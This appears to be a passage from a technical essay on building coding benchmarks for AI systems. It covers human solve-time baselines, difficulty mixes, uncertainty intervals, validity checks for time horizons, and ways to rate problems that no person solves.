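Systems A and B both score 70%. Compared with the short, easy problems, A solves 18 fewer hard problems but only 2 fewer long ones, while B solves 8 fewer hard problems and 15 fewer long ones. A therefore has more trouble with hard ideas and B with length, so their developers have different things to fix.

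A difficulty rating does not separate the two systems. If the easy problems are rated 1500 and the hard ones 2300, the Elo formula gives both systems a rating of about 2240. They would tie whatever the problems' ratings were, because the best-fitting rating for systems that attempt the same problems depends only on how many each one solves, and both solve 140. Splitting the results by difficulty helps a little, since it shows that A solves 94 easy and 46 hard problems while B solves 83 and 57. But it doesn't show that 16 of B's 17 failures on easy problems are on long ones, so those failures look like carelessness.

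Time horizons make the systems look misleadingly different. A solves 78% of the short problems and 62% of the long ones, while B solves 90% and 50%. Fitting METR's equation to these rates gives a 50% horizon of 23 hours for A and 4 hours for B, but A's is extrapolated far beyond the longest problems. At 80% reliability the order reverses, with horizons of about 10 minutes for A and 42 minutes for B. Neither horizon shows that 20 of A's 22 failures on short problems are on hard ones.

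### Which people to time

Whom a benchmark should time depends on the comparison it is meant to support. Newcomers to a codebase are suitable for comparison with an AI agent, but the benchmark has to pay for the hours they spend learning the code. Maintainers' times are suitable for a company's staffing decisions, but few people qualify. For contest problems, contestants with known ratings are best, because a statistical model can use the ratings to adjust their times for ability.

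Few benchmarks publish human times. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) checked about fifteen well-known benchmarks for AI agents and found that only GAIA, which tests general assistants, reports clear human times for each of its levels. The original SWE-bench paper reports none. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the people, and human scores are hard to interpret without that information.

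*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, calls for reporting the number of people tested and any important differences between the human and AI tests. A coding benchmark could adopt these rules and also report details of failed human attempts, which readers need to account for censoring.

Sorting problems into widely separated groups takes fewer people than measuring each problem's time precisely. With the spread assumed earlier, one successful solver's time is usually within a factor of 3.2 of the typical time. A 15-minute problem would then rarely take more than 48 minutes, and a four-hour problem would rarely take less than 75 minutes, so a boundary at one hour separates them. Getting one success on each of the 200 problems would take about 425 hours of work, compared with 1,700 hours for four successes on each. But one time per problem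 gives little information about differences within a group.

Measuring difficulty takes more people, because one success or failure is weak evidence of the share who would succeed. *When AI Difficulty is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) cites a recommendation of at least 10 to 20 responses per item for item response theory. Ten four-hour attempts at each of the 100 long problems would take 4,000 hours. Contest records provide many more attempts for free, but contest time limits make long problems look more difficult than they are. A reasonable compromise is to use contest records to measure the difficulty of short problems and spend the budget on long ones, with a time limit well above the expected solve time.

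### How to spread the problems

The short-hard and long-easy problems separate A from B, but a random selection may contain few of them. Suppose difficulty and log solve time follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.65, the highest that van der Linden reported for an exam. Splitting 200 random problems at the median of each measure would give about 73 short-easy problems, 73 long-hard ones, and only 27 in each of the other two groups. Designers therefore have to deliberately look for them. But a benchmark with four equal groups may not resemble any real mix of work.

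The mix of problems can decide which system scores higher. If the benchmark had 80 short-hard problems and 20 long-easy ones, with the same success rates in each group, B would lead by 72% to 65%. With 20 short-hard problems and 80 long-easy ones, A would lead by 75% to 68%.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, call it measure mismatch when a benchmark's spread of difficulty differs from the one its users care about. They recommend an even spread when nobody knows where systems are likely to differ. Suppose one system leads another by an average of five points across the whole range of difficulty, but the lead could be concentrated in any part of the range. A benchmark with few problems in that part would miss most of the lead, and only an even spread guarantees a measured lead of five points. For a benchmark with a definite purpose,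 the mix of difficulty found in the actual work is better. Publishing the results for each difficulty group lets users apply their own weights.

A large benchmark can still have gaps. Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty from AI models' results and put each benchmark's problems on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Coding benchmark | Problems | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|
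| HumanEval, short Python functions | 164 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| USACO, olympiad problems | 307 | 0.082 | 0.354 |
| SWE-bench-Mini, repository issues | 50 | 0.149 | 0.469 |

HumanEval has more than three times as many problems as SWE-bench-Mini but a larger gap in difficulty. If a model improves only on problems whose difficulty falls inside a gap, its score may not change, and repeated runs can't reveal the improvement. Sun and colleagues filled gaps by having a language model rewrite existing problems until they reached the desired difficulty for AI. Adding three problems reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by about a third on average, but none of the eight benchmarks tested was for coding. The rewritten problems would also need human solve times, since filling a gap in AI difficulty doesn't ensure that a benchmark includes long, easy problems.

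Designers also need problems well beyond what current systems can solve. In January 2026, METR (2026) went from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which made its estimates for the strongest systems much more precise. By February, METR considered the larger set nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks.

### Unsolved problems and limits on the AI system

A problem that nobody in the human sample solved should stay in the benchmark, marked as unsolved. Suppose nobody in the sample and neither AI system solved 20 of the long, hard problems. Dropping them would raise both systems' scores from 70% to 78% without any change in either system.

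Faulty problems should be removed, however. A problem can be unfair even if its reference solution passes the tests. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, note that tests for coding agents often check requirements that the problem statement doesn't mention. The person who wrote the reference solution may have known about those requirements from elsewhere. Every problem that no system solves should therefore be checked by someone who sees only what the agent sees.

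When an AI system runs out of time or money, its attempt counts as a failure at that limit, and the benchmark should record which limit ended it. A time limit matches contest conditions but favours developers who can run many copies at once. A submission limit restricts how much a system can learn from the judge, but the system can still write hundreds of programs before submitting one, as NVIDIA's did. A spending limit covers both the extra copies and the unsubmitted programs, and it can be compared with wages, but prices change and outsiders can't easily check a developer's internal costs.

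Ideally, a benchmark should allow AI systems the same submissions as people and report the share of problems solved at several levels of spending, such as $1, $10 and $100 per problem. A single run with a $100 limit can supply all three results if the benchmark records the amount spent before each submission and the system isn't told the budget. The benchmark should also name the software around the model, which Chen and colleagues call the harness, because the same model can complete longer tasks with a better harness.

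### Reporting uncertainty

The differences between A and B are just large enough to detect with 50 problems per group. If we treat the two systems' results as independent, B's 22-point lead on short, hard problems has a 95% interval of 5 to 39 points, and A's 24-point lead on long, easy ones has an interval of 9 to 39. The overall difference is zero, plus or minus 9 points. Splitting the problems into more groups would give more detail but widen the intervals.

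These intervals assume that the problems are unrelated. If a group consisted of ten families of five nearly identical problems, its 50 results might carry little more information than ten. B's 22-point lead would then have an interval from −17 to 61. A benchmark should therefore compute intervals by resampling whole families. It should also vary the human times within their sampling error, since a problem near the boundary may belong in the other group.

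Rerunning the same system on the same problem is usually a poor use of money, because the results are mostly the same. New problems give more information, although each one needs new human data. Publishing every result for each problem costs almost nothing and lets others test a different grouping or model.

### Five questions about validity

Nguyen and Fithian list five questions to ask before expressing AI ability in an outside unit such as human time. In their study of METR's data, they tested only the last two and assumed good answers to the others. A contest benchmark would have to answer all five.

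Contest problems represent software engineering poorly, so conclusions drawn from a contest benchmark should be limited to well-specified programming problems.

One number for ability and one for difficulty are enough only if the abler system has a better chance on every problem. A and B break this rule, because B does better on short, hard problems and A does better on long, easy ones. Designers can test for this by fitting a model with two abilities per system. If it predicts held-out results better than a model with one, a single rating leaves out a real difference between the systems.

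The human measure should be accurate and mean the same thing for every task. Contest logs don't meet this standard if some times run from the start of the round and others from the first reading of the problem. Times from rated contestants and paid newcomers aren't directly comparable either. A benchmark needs to measure solve time the same way for every task and use one population of solvers, or use a model that adjusts for the differences.

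Nguyen and Fithian test how well human solve time predicts AI difficulty, which they call predictiveness, by comparing the variation in difficulty that time explains with the variation left over. They look for a rise of at least 0.71 standard deviations in difficulty for each standard deviation rise in log time, the slope at which the two are equal. On a contest benchmark, this test should compare problems of similar human difficulty. Among the easy problems in the example, A's success rate is 96% on short problems and 92% on long ones, while B's drops from 98% to 68%. Solve time is therefore a useful predictor for B but a poor one for A.

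Nguyen and Fithian use "comparability" to mean that a step of a given size means the same thing everywhere on the scale. The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes in METR's data shows that designers can't assume this, so they should look for similar stretches in contest data. When a horizon isn't valid, Nguyen and Fithian suggest reporting plain ability estimates, although these are harder to explain to the public.

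### Predicting results from task features

Designers also want to know how difficult a new task will be before running any AI systems on it. They can't use ordinary item response theory for this, because it estimates a task's difficulty from results. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed a general method that estimates difficulties for tasks with results, then trains a second model to predict those difficulties from the tasks' features. It worked well for many datasets but poorly for two sets of text reviews.

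Ge and colleagues adapted this method to coding agents. They first fitted an item response theory model to published results. They then described each task with 15 ratings from language models, such as how much specialised knowledge it needs, how complex the solution is and how many files the fix is likely to affect. They also tried embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. A linear model predicted the difficulty of new tasks from these features. The logistic formula then gives an agent's chance of success from the task's predicted difficulty and the agent's ability.

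Their measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 0.5. The baseline for new tasks knows only each agent's average success rate:

| Tasks being predicted | Baseline | Task ratings | With the tasks' own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
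| New tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro, after training on other benchmarks | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |

The ratings are therefore useful for planning a benchmark, but they cannot replace running agents, especially when the benchmark is new. On SWE-bench Verified, accuracy rose from 0.786 with the problem statement alone to 0.845 with the tests, solution and repository added.

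Fitting the ratings to real results is probably safer than relying on a language model for the final ratings. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) asked GPT-4o to label 1,825 LeetCode problems as easy, medium or hard, and it matched the site's labels only 38% of the time. A model trained on explicit features of the problems matched 86%. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap may be a different size for current ones.

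Ge and colleagues did not include human solve time among their 15 features. Adding its logarithm to the linear model would test whether it adds information beyond ratings of scope and complexity. The times would have to come from people, because a language model's estimate would mostly reuse the same text and a BRIDGE prediction already comes from AI results.

Solve time would be more useful if its effect could differ between systems. In Ge and colleagues' model, a task has the same difficulty for every agent, so it can't represent the contrast between A and B. A version that can would be

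log-odds of success = ability − difficulty − *g* × log₂(*t*)

where *t* is the human solve time and *g* is how much length affects a particular system. On the easy problems in the example, *g* is about 0.18 for A and 0.78 for B. "Difficulty" here has to come from features or human success rates that exclude length, or the model would count length twice.

However, the reason to time people is to learn what the results mean. Prediction alone doesn't justify it, because running several agents on a new task is much cheaper than paying one programmer for an hour. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for an average agent's run through the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or a dollar or less per task.

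### Problems that no person solves

When no person solves a problem, it has no solve time and no ordinary difficulty rating. Four substitutes can be used, and they measure different things.

A *lower limit* on difficulty uses only people's actual results. None of the 12 finalists solved problem E in AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final. If each had the same independent chance *p* of solving it, the chance that all 12 would fail is (1 − *p*)¹², which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds 22%. In Elo terms, the problem is therefore probably at least 220 points above a typical finalist, under the conditions of that contest. If 100 such people had failed, the limit would be about 610 points. Both figures assume that everyone seriously tried the problem. The limit also can't rank two unsolved problems, because it depends on how many people failed, not on how close they came to a solution. A lower limit on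 solve time has the same weakness.

An *expert estimate* gives a number of hours, so it can extend a time horizon to longer tasks. But experts can't compare their estimate with a successful attempt, and they may be wrong about whether a person could solve the problem. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that difficulty labels lose their meaning once people can't tell a hard question from a badly posed one. Estimates are most useful for long tasks made of familiar steps, like a much larger car park problem. A benchmark should mark them as estimates and also report its results without them.

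*Difficulty inferred from AI results* can rank problems that are too hard for people, as long as some AI systems solve them and others fail. On problems people can solve, it can match human difficulty well. In *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), ten language models and 120 students took the same eight-problem programming exam, and the two groups' pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.87. A single AI reviewer then rated the difficulty of problems from their statements and reference answers. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.87 with students' pass rates on 79 problems from other exams, but only −0.55 on 106 problems from an introductory course. The match therefore depends on who the people are, and it can't be checked on problems that no person solves.

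AI results also require a way to mark the answers. In Marro and colleagues' method, one model writes a question and its own answer, and the question is dropped if another model finds a specific error in either. A second model then answers the question, and the first must accept that answer or point to an error. Other models judge any dispute, and people decide when the judges disagree. A statistical model similar to item response theory then estimates the question's difficulty from which models succeeded. Marro and colleagues tested this on mathematics, but it would suit code, where a critic could demonstrate an error with an input that makes the program fail. An answer that survives may still be wrong, because the critics may have missed an error.

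*Open-ended scoring* measures how good a solution is, so it works even for problems that no one has solved. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 unresolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Four AI models score each submission on correctness, completeness and progress. The scores depend on the judges, however, and AI models can rate their own work above better work by people.

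Programming often allows a more reliable version, because a computer can measure the result. In GSO, one of the benchmarks in Ge and colleagues' study, agents try to make software faster and succeed if it runs at least 95% as fast as an expert's version. Reporting the speed itself would also show any improvement beyond the expert's. Item response models for partial credit could combine such scores with ordinary passes and failures, an extension that Ge and colleagues suggest. For problems without a measurable result, difficulty inferred from AI results is the better way to rank AI systems. Only the lower limit is evidence about people, so a benchmark should report it in either case.
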